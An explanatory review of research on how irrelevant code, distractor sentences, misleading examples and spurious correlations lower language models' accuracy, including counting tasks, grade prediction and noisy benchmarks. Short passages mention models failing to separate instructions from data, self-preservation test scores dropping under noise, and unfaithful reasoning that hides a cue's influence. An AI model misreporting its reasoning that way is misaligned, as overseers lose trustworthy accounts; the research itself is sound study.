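# How spurious correlations and misleading code change language models' answers

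## How context can mislead a language model

A large language model can answer a question correctly when given only the question, but get it wrong when the input includes other text. Misleading context is any text in the input, beyond the question itself, that makes a wrong answer more likely. It may be an irrelevant program, a comment that misdescribes some code, someone's earlier wrong attempt, or the output of a broken tool. This matters because models in practical use seldom receive a question alone. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads long source files, execution logs and tool outputs before making one small edit.

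Suppose someone gives a model the prices 4, 6 and 10 and asks for the total. The answer is 20. Now suppose the prompt also contains this Python code:

```python
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices[1:])

def initials(name):
    return "".join(word[0] for word in name.split())

# leaves out the first price
def total_all(prices):
    return sum(prices)
```

Python counts positions from zero, so `prices[1:]` leaves out the first price and the top function returns 16. The middle function turns a name into initials and has nothing to do with prices. The last function's comment is false, but its code correctly adds up all the prices, for a total of 20.

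### One stream of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. For each new token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary from all the preceding text, including the question, all three functions, and its own output so far. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, call this a full connection because each token may depend on every earlier one.

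Nothing in this arrangement marks the request for a total as the question or the function for initials as noise. Chat systems do put special markers around the developer's instructions and the user's message, but the markers are themselves tokens, and a model has to learn from training how to treat them. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a different architecture, observes that current designs have no built-in way to tell instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none reliably separated the two, even with the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Telling relevant text from noise is a somewhat different task from telling instructions from data, but a model has to learn both from examples and can learn either imperfectly.

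Some evidence about the mechanism comes from *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which measured how a short context placed before simple factual questions changed the probability of each possible next token. Any token that had appeared in the context became more probable, even if it had nothing to do with the question. For example, after the single random word "Promotion", the models gave "Promotion" a higher probability as the colour of a mango. Such tokens normally have a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and the context could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. Even a hundredfold rise brings them to only about 10% at most, so the right answer can easily remain the most probable. By the same mechanism, a stray "16" in the prompt would become a slightly likelier total for the three prices. The study tested only GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of at most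 13 billion parameters, all small and now old, so the size of the effect in current systems remains an open question.

A language model can be misled even when it works a problem out in writing. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, which *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) measures by the number of reasoning tokens. More test-time compute usually helps, but on some tasks accuracy falls as the trace grows, a pattern called inverse scaling.

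A model's written steps do not shield its final answer from the rest of the prompt, because the answer can still draw on all the text before it. Bao and colleagues tested this by holding the written steps fixed and adding a remark to the instruction, such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong value. On sums of long numbers, the remark reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, from 78.2% to 22.8%. On school mathematics problems, the same kind of remark made almost no difference (74.2% against 74.6%). So for that model, the steps governed the answer on the school problems but hardly at all on the sums.

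### Irrelevant, false, or true but unreliable

The initials function is irrelevant context because it has no bearing on the total. Such context is a distractor when it looks as if it might matter, like an extra number in a word problem. The term "irrelevant" covers very different kinds of text. Niu and colleagues point out that neither "Japan is in Asia" nor a string of nonsense tells anyone which continent Greece is on, yet the two are unlikely to have the same effect. Related text that didn't supply the answer sometimes even improved the model's response. Asked to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian in Russia came first, it favoured "Spanish", presumably because the added sentence made clear what kind of answer was needed.

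False context is relevant to the question but wrong. Examples are the faulty `total` function and the comment above the correct one. Which text counts as false depends on what the user wants to know. If the user asks what the faulty function returns, the answer should be 16, and that function is the only relevant text in the prompt. If the user asks about the last function, the code determines what it returns, and the comment is the false context. In experiments by Niu and colleagues, false statements influenced answers more than true ones did. "Japan is in Africa" increased the preference for "Africa" as an answer to the question about Greece more than "Japan is in Asia" increased the preference for "Asia".

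Context can also mislead a model when all of it is true and relevant. Suppose a prompt asks for the total of the prices 4, 6, 10 and includes two solved examples: 1, 2, 3 with total 6, and 2, 5, 7 with total 14. In all three lists, the last price equals the sum of the others, so doubling it gives the correct total. The link between the last price and the total is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in some data but does not come from what makes the answer right. A model that doubles the last price instead of adding is using a shortcut, a rule based on a surface feature that replaces working the problem out. Testing the model on lists like these wouldn't reveal the shortcut, but changing the 10 to 11 would, because the correct total is then 21 and the shortcut gives 22.

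*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Its best-known example is an image classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows, and so misses a cow on a beach. A language model may learn such a rule in training, or form one from the solved examples in a single prompt.

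### Dropping a sound rule for a cue

A prior is what a model expects before it looks at the details of a case. In the prices example, the model can start with a good prior, that a total is the sum of all the items. Another prior is that students who study more get better grades.

The model answers 20 to the bare question but 16 when the prompt includes the faulty function. It has shifted from general reasoning to a specific cue, using the detail `[1:]` instead of the ordinary meaning of a total. This is different from not knowing the answer. A model that cannot add three numbers gets the question wrong with or without the code, so the code doesn't explain its error.

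The specific wrong answer also helps identify the cause of the error. An answer of 16 suggests that the faulty function influenced the model, since the function returns that value. An answer of 19 looks more like an arithmetic slip, which extra text can cause without supplying any rule to follow. An experiment that records only whether answers are right or wrong cannot distinguish these causes. Even repeated answers of 16 show only that the function changed the answer, not how this happened inside the model.

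### The clean baseline

To tell whether misleading material caused a wrong answer or the model would have got the question wrong anyway, experimenters need to measure its baseline performance on the same questions without that material. If they used a different set of questions for the baseline, one set might be harder than the other.

Setting a fair baseline takes care. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) first strip the comments from every program and standardise its layout, so that the clean and altered versions differ only in the alteration. They then run each altered program to confirm that it still works. If researchers keep only the questions that a model got right in one trial, some of those successes will have been luck, and the score would drop somewhat on a second trial even without misleading text. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so Zhang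 and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question without added text and 20 with it, and estimated how much apparent change repeated sampling would produce by itself.

Studies report the fall in a model's score in two ways. A difference in percentage points is one score minus the other, while a relative drop divides that difference by the clean baseline. Lam and colleagues use both. They asked models to state what a short program returns, and in one condition the programs had renamed variables, roundabout conditions and useless extra code all at once. On one of their two sets of programs, GPT-4o fell from 71.3% to 60.6%, a loss of 10.7 points and a relative drop of 15%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 36.0% to 27.4%, a smaller loss of 8.5 points (calculated before the scores were rounded) but a larger relative drop of 24%. Which model looks more fragile therefore depends on which measure a paper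 reports.

### From word overlap to GSM-IC

Work on shortcuts in language models predates chat assistants, and an early focus was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. The standard training set encouraged this, because 2,158 of its examples fitted the word-overlap rule and only 261 went against it. They built a test set, HANS, in which the rule fails half the time. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". Four models that had scored well on the usual test were nearly always right when the rule gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it gave the wrong one. Guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, the strongest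 of the four, scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data, because other work had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects and because adding examples like those in HANS to the training set reduced the problem.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) brought the question to large language models and their prompts. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark, GSM-IC, from 100 school mathematics problems that at least one prompting method could solve. They made an average of about forty variants of each problem by adding a single irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the shoe size of someone's neighbour, and checked by hand that the answers stayed the same. With a prompt that showed a worked solution, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0%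 of the clean problems and 72.4% of the altered ones, a relative loss of about 24%. It solved 63.1% of the altered problems when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was on another topic. It solved every variant of only 6 of the 100 problems, but this is a strict measure because one error was enough to fail a problem. The clean score may be slightly too high because the problems were chosen partly for being solvable, but this could hardly account for the whole drop.

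Irrelevant text still affects language models, but the large average losses of 2023 are no guide to how the strongest current models perform. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that distractors in synthetic mathematics problems affected both the choice of steps and the arithmetic. But when Zhang and colleagues put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless letter strings before questions from four benchmarks, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of them. Some answers improved and others got worse, and these changes largely cancelled out. Gema and colleagues tested models on GSM-IC using only the hardest kind of inserted sentence, which stayed on topic, mentioned people connected with the problem and used numbers of a similar size. Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini kept high accuracy however long they reasoned.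 Gema and colleagues note that the GSM-IC sentences are easy distractors, which merely resemble the problem around them, and for their own tests they wrote distractors much harder than the question.

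## Counting questions with irrelevant code and mathematics added

Gema and colleagues added their own, harder distractors to a trivial question. In their two main counting tasks, each prompt names two items, such as a fork and a spoon, gives one to five distractors, and then asks how many items there are. The answer is always 2. Misleading Python uses short pieces of code as distractors, while Misleading Math uses numerical statements, often about probabilities. Each task has 2,500 questions, 500 for each number of distractors.

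A Misleading Python prompt with one distractor looks roughly like this. The code comes from an example that Gema and colleagues give, and the sentences around it are a paraphrase:

```
You have a cat and a dog, but you don't know their breeds.
Your friend runs this code:

import math
math.factorial(3) // math.gcd(8, 12)

and tells you that it has to do with the pets.
Calculate how many pets you have.
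```

The factorial of 3 is 6, and the greatest common divisor of 8 and 12 is 4. The `//` operator divides 6 by 4 and drops the remainder, which gives 1. The code is correct but irrelevant, and a model that used it to count the pets would answer 1. In the Misleading Math example from Gema and colleagues, the items are an apple and an orange, and the friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel.

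The insertions contain hints as well as irrelevant material. The friend falsely claims that the code is related to the pets, and some of the mathematical statements are about the total, for example that it is very unlikely to exceed 38. This is true, since the correct total is 2, but people rarely give such hints about a number everyone already knows, so the hint implies that the total is uncertain. The tasks may therefore partly measure how seriously a model takes a speaker's hints, and not only how well it ignores noise.

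### Three ways to vary the length of reasoning

Gema and colleagues tested nine reasoning models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI, and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They ran a compressed version of R1, which may behave somewhat differently from the full model.

In the controlled setup, the researchers told each model how much to reason. For the Claude and open-weight models, the system prompt gave a budget in tokens, added a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and told the model to use all its thinking tokens. For the shortest condition, the researchers switched reasoning off. OpenAI's models don't allow that, so they used the built-in low, medium and high settings for those. All the models wrote more when given a larger budget, but not in proportion to it. Each point on the graphs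 shows the average accuracy at one requested budget against the average number of tokens the models actually wrote.

In the natural setup, the researchers used the system prompt to request step-by-step reasoning and did not mention a budget. They sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and averaged accuracy at each rank. Each rank includes one answer to every question, so hard questions cannot be overrepresented among the longer answers.

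In the cautioned setup, the model was given budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens but told it didn't have to use them all. This tests whether the instruction to use every token caused the results in the controlled setup.

All three setups compare short and long reasoning on prompts that already contain distractors. Neither task includes a version without distractors as a baseline, but this matters little because all of these models could almost certainly count a cat and a dog. In the condition with zero reasoning tokens, there is no separate reasoning trace, but the answer can still contain some working. In one published example, Claude Opus 4 had its reasoning switched off but still listed the facts and explained its answer before giving it.

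### How accuracy changed

Gema and colleagues report three of the nine models in most detail:

| Model | Python, controlled | Python, natural | Mathematics, controlled | Mathematics, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Falls from near 100% to about 80% | Falls, but less steeply | Falls from near 100% to 85–90% | Falls by a similar amount |
| o3 | Rises with length, from a lower level | Rises with one distractor, noisy with more | Stays high | Slips slightly, stays above 92% |
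| DeepSeek R1 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear trend | Falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors |

They counted a change as a real trend only if accuracy moved by more than 2% and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

The Claude models showed the most consistent decline, with all three losing accuracy on both tasks as they reasoned for longer in the controlled setup. One mathematical distractor was enough to produce this decline in Sonnet 3.7, while Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 showed it only with several. Adding distractors also made the models write longer reasoning traces, even though the question remained just as easy.

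On Misleading Python, OpenAI's models became more accurate as they reasoned for longer, but they started low, and Opus 4 was more accurate than they were even at its worst. Whether a model's accuracy rises or falls with longer reasoning therefore doesn't determine which model is the better choice. On Misleading Math, o3 wrote shorter traces than the other two models in the table, which may partly explain its stability.

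For some models, the effect of longer reasoning depended on the distractor. In the controlled setup, Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning on the mathematical distractors but got worse on the code. QwQ-32B also improved on the mathematics, but its accuracy on the code hardly changed. In the natural setup, however, all three open-weight models became less accurate on Misleading Math as their reasoning got longer.

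Other kinds of inserted text had almost no effect. Gema and colleagues tried remarks about cognitive biases, philosophical remarks about the essence of an apple, and statements about how language models behave, such as a claim that 90% of models agree with a user who says the total is 4. Accuracy stayed close to 100% at every length, and the largest fall was about 2 points. They attribute this to models' ability to dismiss text from a domain unrelated to the counting problem, but they inconsistently describe the Python snippets as out-of-domain in one place and in-domain in another. Another possibility is that code and probabilities, unlike philosophical remarks, give a model something to work out.

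Longer reasoning also did not lower accuracy on several standard sets of school arithmetic problems, although the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on those. The researchers then tested tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Some of these include a distracting easier task or misleading solved examples. Accuracy on the prize tasks mostly stayed flat or rose with longer reasoning. Gema and colleagues designed their own tasks to bring out a decline, so their results show that a decline can happen but provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

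### What the traces contain

One published case shows how an answer went wrong. The prompt in Gema and colleagues begins with a board game and a video game, followed by four distractors:

- a 13% probability that the games came from abroad
- a friend's view that there are very unlikely to be more than 38 games
- a 61% probability about who gave each game
- the friend's view that the total is very likely divisible by 2

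With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it answered 26.

Early in the trace, the model wrote that it was probably overcomplicating the problem and that the total could be just 2. It then went back to the percentages, wrote that their precision might mean something deeper, and looked for a related even number below 38, arriving at 26, which is 13 times 2. Later it returned to the plain reading and called it straightforward, but still chose 26. In the final answer, it explained that the word "calculate" suggested using the given numbers mathematically instead of just counting.

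The model built the 26 from figures in the distractors, which suggests that the distractors caused the error, as with the 16 in the earlier price example. It did not answer two, the reasonable answer when two games are named. But the main results are accuracies, which do not show how many of the wrong answers arose this way.

Gema and colleagues describe the same sequence in other traces, where the model gets distracted, reaches the simple answer, and then gets distracted again. They found this pattern in both the controlled and the natural setup by reading traces, but did not count how many fit it. They also observed that the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which often helps with ordinary word problems because the numbers in them are usually relevant.

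### Trivial questions that look like famous puzzles

From the traces, Gema and colleagues also hypothesized that models judge how hard a question is by the way it is framed. They tested this with 812 trivial questions written in the style of well-known puzzles. One imitates the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people has a 50.7% chance of including at least two who share a birthday. Their version mentions a room of n people, gives the 50.7% figure, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. They note that Google DeepMind put such a question on a recruitment page to screen out the use of language models.

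This set includes 92 questions with no distractors and 180 each with one, three, five and seven distractors. In the controlled setup, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 again became less accurate as they reasoned longer. They typically began by stating that the problem resembled a particular paradox, then applied that paradox's complicated solution. Paradox-like wording is only spuriously correlated with hard questions, since the wording doesn't determine what the question is.

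In the controlled setup, adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy for all the models, and for o3 most of all. Gema and colleagues' explanation is that the extra text made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so o3 answered the question as written. If they are right, one kind of irrelevant text helped by hiding a stronger false cue. For o3, this explanation rests on accuracy scores alone, because the researchers could not examine its reasoning traces. The distractors might also have helped in another way, perhaps by making it more obvious that the prompt was a trick question. Rewording the puzzles to make them less familiar, without adding anything, would help separate these explanations. In the natural setup, o3's accuracy stayed about the same at all lengths, while the other two models' accuracy declined there as well.

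### Does longer reasoning cause the errors?

In the natural setup, the length of the model's reasoning is not fixed, and the model may write more when it gets stuck. Getting stuck could then lead to both a long trace and a wrong answer, without the length causing the error. Ranking five answers to the same question controls for differences between questions but not between attempts.

Suppose a model gets confused at random in 20% of its attempts, and that confused attempts are always wrong and always longer than the others. Its overall accuracy is 80%. The longest of five answers is wrong whenever at least one of the five attempts is confused, and the probability of that is

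$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

The shortest answer is wrong only if all five attempts are confused, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. Accuracy would fall from almost 100% for the shortest answer to 33% for the longest, even though length caused none of the errors.

DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% could be partly or wholly of this kind. It is the largest decline on either task, but it appeared only in the natural setup, not when the researchers set the reasoning budget. A third task from Gema and colleagues adds to the doubt. It consists of 200 logic puzzles in which a long list of clues determines who sits where and who likes what. In the natural setup, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models. In the controlled setup, the three Claude models and o3-mini generally did better with larger budgets. The researchers conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when no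 budget is set, but the same pattern would appear if confusion made answers both longer and less accurate. The longest traces contain repeated doubts about the models' own deductions, which fits either explanation.

The controlled setup deals with this problem better. The researchers asked every question at every budget and grouped the answers by requested budget rather than actual length. A model's confusion on an attempt cannot affect the budget requested for it, so differences between budgets must come from the instructions or from chance.

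But the instructions change more than the length of the reasoning. A large budget and the word "ultrathink" suggest that the question is hard, which might lead a model to look for a hidden meaning in the percentages. The order to use every token also discourages it from stopping once it has the answer. In the board-game trace, the plain answer appeared early and the model went on writing, which fits this description.

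The cautioned setup keeps the token budget but doesn't order the model to use it. All three Claude models still lost accuracy on the mathematical distractors as their reasoning got longer. On the code distractors, Claude Opus 4 lost less accuracy than in the controlled setup, so the order seems to explain part of its decline but not all of it. However, even an optional budget of 16,384 tokens is unusual for a question about counting two pets, so the model may still take it as a sign that the question is hard. A more direct test would stop a single reasoning trace at several points and ask for an answer at each one, which would keep the prompt the same.

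The evidence that longer reasoning harms accuracy is strongest for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which became less accurate as their reasoning got longer on both counting tasks in all three setups. Confusion alone would not explain the controlled results, and the wording about budgets would not explain the natural ones. The two together could still explain the whole pattern, but it is at least as plausible that longer reasoning really does make these models less accurate. The evidence is much weaker for R1, and the controlled results for o3 on the Python task suggest the opposite effect.

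The study first appeared in July 2025, and a peer-reviewed journal published it that December. No one appears to have published a formal critique of the counting tasks or a rerun of them on models released in 2026, so we don't know whether the strongest current models still make these mistakes.

### Distractors added to harder questions

Counting two items is an artificial task, and distractors might have a different effect on harder questions. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested this with NoisyBench, a benchmark of 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets. The questions cover finding answers in documents, reasoning, using tools, and alignment, which here means tests of social bias and of a model's statements about itself. They also tested several remedies, which a later section describes.

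The researchers gave the models each question in four versions. The first had no added text and was the baseline. The second included unrelated documents from a pool of 100, and the third included unrelated chat histories from a pool of 20. The fourth included a "hard negative" distractor, which resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. For the reasoning and alignment questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these distractors, and a language model then checked that they neither changed the correct answer nor gave it away. For the document questions, the researchers used the hard negatives from the original datasets.

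The table gives the average clean score for each model, and the relative drop that Lee and colleagues report for each kind of added text:

| Model | Clean average | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% |
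| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% |

Every model's score fell the most with hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest clean score but still lost a larger share of it than three of the other models did.

The researchers averaged the scores with the harmonic mean, which makes the drops look larger than an ordinary average would. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so a single score near zero pulls the whole average down. The headline drop of 80.6% is for the smallest DeepSeek model, whose harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3. Most of that fall came from one dataset, a simulation of retail customer service, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores shows a smaller but still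 large drop of 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop is 29% with the ordinary average and 38% with the harmonic mean.

The losses also varied widely between datasets. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. Models again differed in their resistance to mathematical distractors, with DeepSeek-R1-0528 falling from 76.0 to 41.4 on the same AIME problems.

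In the paper's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of social bias fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with hard negatives, but only to 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chats. Lee and colleagues nevertheless cite the fall to 60.5 as evidence that merely random text can make a model misaligned. Random text did hurt alignment scores elsewhere. For instance, unrelated chats cut the same model's score on questions about self-preservation from 84.4 to 53.7.

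In another test, Lee and colleagues gave the models tools such as a document retriever and a calculator. The tools improved results on the clean questions, but when the prompt contained any of the three kinds of distractor, the models did worse with tools than without them. The researchers attribute this to models treating the distractors as evidence and carrying early mistakes into later steps.

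Lee and colleagues also report inverse scaling on the noisy questions. To examine this, they sorted the question-distractor pairs into five groups by how similar the two texts were in meaning. As similarity rose, the models wrote longer traces and got fewer answers right. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the amount of text to read does not by itself explain the extra reasoning. The effect of similarity is consistent with the counting tasks, where code and probabilities affected the models and philosophical musings did not. These results do not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a closely related distractor could lengthen the trace and mislead the model separately.

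Adding more hard negatives, up to ten per question, also made the models less certain of their output. Lee and colleagues measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

Finally, they returned to the Misleading Math questions and examined attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. They compared right and wrong answers from one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, and found that it had given the distractors far more attention when it answered wrongly. Attending to the distractors may have caused the errors, or a trace that had already gone wrong may have kept referring back to the distractors.

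## Predictions that drift to uninformative features

The counting questions have one right answer, and the other details in the prompt are irrelevant. In practical predictions, several facts often seem relevant, and the model has to decide how much weight to give each. Gema and colleagues asked the same nine reasoning models to predict students' grades, to test whether longer reasoning would lead a model away from the sound prior that more study goes with better grades.

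### The grades task

The data come from a public survey of 2,000 university students. Each record lists the hours a student spends per day on study, extracurricular activities, sleep, socialising and physical activity, along with their stress level, gender and ID number. The model has to predict the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Study hours are the best predictor. Their correlation with the true grade is 0.73, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Several other features have little or no correlation with the grade.

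The researchers picked 500 students and asked about each one with no solved examples (zero-shot), with 8, and with 16. Each example, or demonstration, gave the record and grade of another randomly chosen student. The researchers varied reasoning length in the same ways as for the counting tasks.

The researchers measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Large errors count for more than they would in a plain average, so errors of 1 and 3 points give 2.24 rather than 2. The threshold for a real trend was 0.05 for this error, compared with 2% for accuracy in the counting tasks.

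### Less weight on study hours

Claude Opus 4's predictions of one student's grade became less accurate as its reasoning budget grew. The student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4, spent 9 on physical activity and had moderate stress. His true grade was 7.3. The model predicted 7.2 with reasoning switched off, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. In both reasoning traces, it counted the study hours in his favour but argued that so much exercise on so little sleep would exhaust him. This argument is much more plausible than the one for 26 games instead of two, so the mistake is harder to spot.

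Gema and colleagues looked for the same drift across all the students by calculating how strongly each model's predictions correlated with each feature. Without reasoning, Opus 4's zero-shot predictions only slightly overweighted the wrong features. As the reasoning budget grew, the predictions correlated less with study hours and more with sleep, stress and physical activity. The correlation between predicted and true grades also fell for the Claude models. For o3, that correlation started very low and followed a U-shape, and for DeepSeek R1 it fell, rose and fell again.

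Zero-shot error grew with longer reasoning for only some models. In the controlled setup, where the prompt sets a reasoning budget, it clearly grew for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, and less consistently for R1. Qwen3-32B became more accurate, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, o3 and QwQ-32B were noisy or flat. In the natural setup, where the model chooses its own reasoning length, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse. Some of the paper's captions and appendices describe a wider decline, covering all three Claude models and o3, but the shorter list fits the paper's own thresholds.

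A further problem is that R1's apparent decline could come from a handful of copied ID numbers. In several cases the model gave the student's ID number instead of a grade, so the researchers capped errors at 1,000. Each budget had about 1,500 answers, so a single capped error would add about 0.67 to the average error, and far more to the average squared error.

### What the shift costs

A simple calculation shows why moving weight to an uninformative feature makes predictions worse. Suppose a model predicts a grade ($y$) from only two features, study hours ($x_1$) and sleep hours ($x_2$). All three variables are standardised by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, so each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model's prediction is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the weights set how much each feature counts. Its mean squared error is the average of $(w_1x_1 +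 w_2x_2 - y)^2$.

When this square is multiplied out, the average of each squared variable is 1 and the average of each product is a correlation. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the features' correlations with the grade, and $c$ for their correlation with each other, the result is

$$\text{MSE} = 1 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2c - 2w_1r_1 - 2w_2r_2.$$

As an illustration, let $r_1 = 0.7$, $r_2 = 0$ and $c = 0$, so that study hours predict the grade and sleep does not. These numbers are made up and do not come from the experiment:

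| Weight on study | Weight on sleep | Mean squared error | Root error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.49 | 1.22 |

The best weights are 0.7 for study hours and 0 for sleep. Moving half the weight to sleep raises the root-mean-square error from 0.71 to 0.87. Half of the increase in squared error comes from underusing study hours and half from the noise that sleep adds. Moving all the weight to sleep gives a larger error than predicting the average grade for everyone.

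If the features are correlated with each other, the term with $c$ also matters. With $c = -0.4$, the even split gives a root error of 0.81 instead of 0.87, because the two parts of the prediction partly cancel.

Standardising also hides errors that shift every prediction by the same amount. A model that predicts each student's grade two points too low has a root error of 2, even if it gives every feature the right weight. Opus 4's fall from 7.2 to 5 for the student above might partly reflect such a shift. A uniform shift doesn't change correlations, so the falling correlation between the Claude models' predictions and the true grades is better evidence of a change in weights than the growing error is.

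### Which feature moved the prediction?

Even the correlations do not directly reveal the weights, because the features in this dataset depend on each other. In the student records that Gema and colleagues print in full, the five activities add up to exactly 24 hours, so an extra hour of study means an hour less of something else. A model that used only physical activity, and predicted lower grades for students who did more of it, could produce predictions that rise with study hours.

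The survey's creators calculated stress from study and sleep hours, so students who study a lot tend to count as highly stressed. These students also tend to get good grades. If a model treats stress as a sign of lower grades, it may predict lower grades for the students who study the most. Stress may therefore be informative in these data, and part of the model's mistake may be getting the direction of the relationship wrong.

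A feature that the model discusses in its trace need not be the one that changed its prediction. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training* (2026) describes a known example in which the prompt adds that a famous professor favours option C. The model tends to choose C whether or not it is correct, and then writes a justification that does not reflect the cue's influence. In the grades task, the model might likewise predict a low number for some other reason and then mention exercise and sleep to explain it.

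A more direct test would change part of a student's record and ask for a new prediction. For example, moving three hours from physical activity to socialising would leave study, sleep and the 24-hour total unchanged. If the prediction rose from 5 to 7, physical activity or socialising must have mattered, whatever the trace contained. Repeating such changes for many students would give a much better estimate of the weights at each reasoning length.

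### Why solved examples help

Every model made smaller errors when the prompt included other students' grades. With these examples, longer reasoning also stopped making predictions worse, except for o3-mini. With 16 examples, Opus 4's predictions correlated more strongly with study hours at every reasoning budget.

The examples provide evidence about which features matter. In one published case, the student whose grade the model had to predict studied for 9.5 hours a day, slept for only 5.4 and had high stress. Without examples, a model might expect the lack of sleep and the stress to lower her grade, but one example was a student with 9.4 hours of study, 5.2 hours of sleep, high stress and a grade of 8.98. Opus 4 predicted 8.7 without reasoning and 8.9 with a long reasoning trace, and the true grade was also 8.98. The examples let the model estimate $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the formula instead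 of guessing them.

The examples could also help in other ways. Gema and colleagues found from the traces that the model looked for the most similar students and used their grades as a guide, which works even if the model never learns which feature matters. The examples also show what a typical grade is, which would correct a general tendency to predict grades that are too low. The stronger correlation with study hours suggests that the model's weighting of the features did improve, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in error came from this.

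Sixteen examples are usually enough to reveal a correlation as strong as 0.73. But in a sample that small, an unrelated feature can easily have a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 with the grade by chance. A model may learn this accidental link from the examples as well.

### Examples that carry the cue

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) deliberately linked a meaningless cue to one label. In their main experiments, they gave models four labelled examples, such as positive and negative film reviews, and added the cue to the end of every example with that label. The cue could be a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." A model could then label a new review either by its meaning or by the cue. To find out which it used, the researchers added the cue to test reviews with the opposite label.

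With the sentence as the cue, the accuracy of OPT-13B, the largest of the six models, fell from 96.0% to 62.3% on one set of film reviews. GPT-2 large fell from 63.5% to 10.7% on another. Guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-2 large was following the cue rather than guessing. The cue made little difference when it appeared only in the examples or only in the test reviews, so it is unlikely that the added words lowered accuracy simply by changing the meaning of the text.

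Tang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. With the sentence cue, OPT-13B lost more accuracy than the smaller OPT models on both sets of film reviews. On product reviews, however, it lost 34.6 points, while the smallest OPT model lost 49.8. In a task that asked for the name of a film's director, with a word cue on both sides of the name, the smallest OPT model lost 15.6 points and the largest lost 6.6. The smallest GPT-2 model lost almost nothing to the word cue on reviews, but its accuracy was close to chance from the start.

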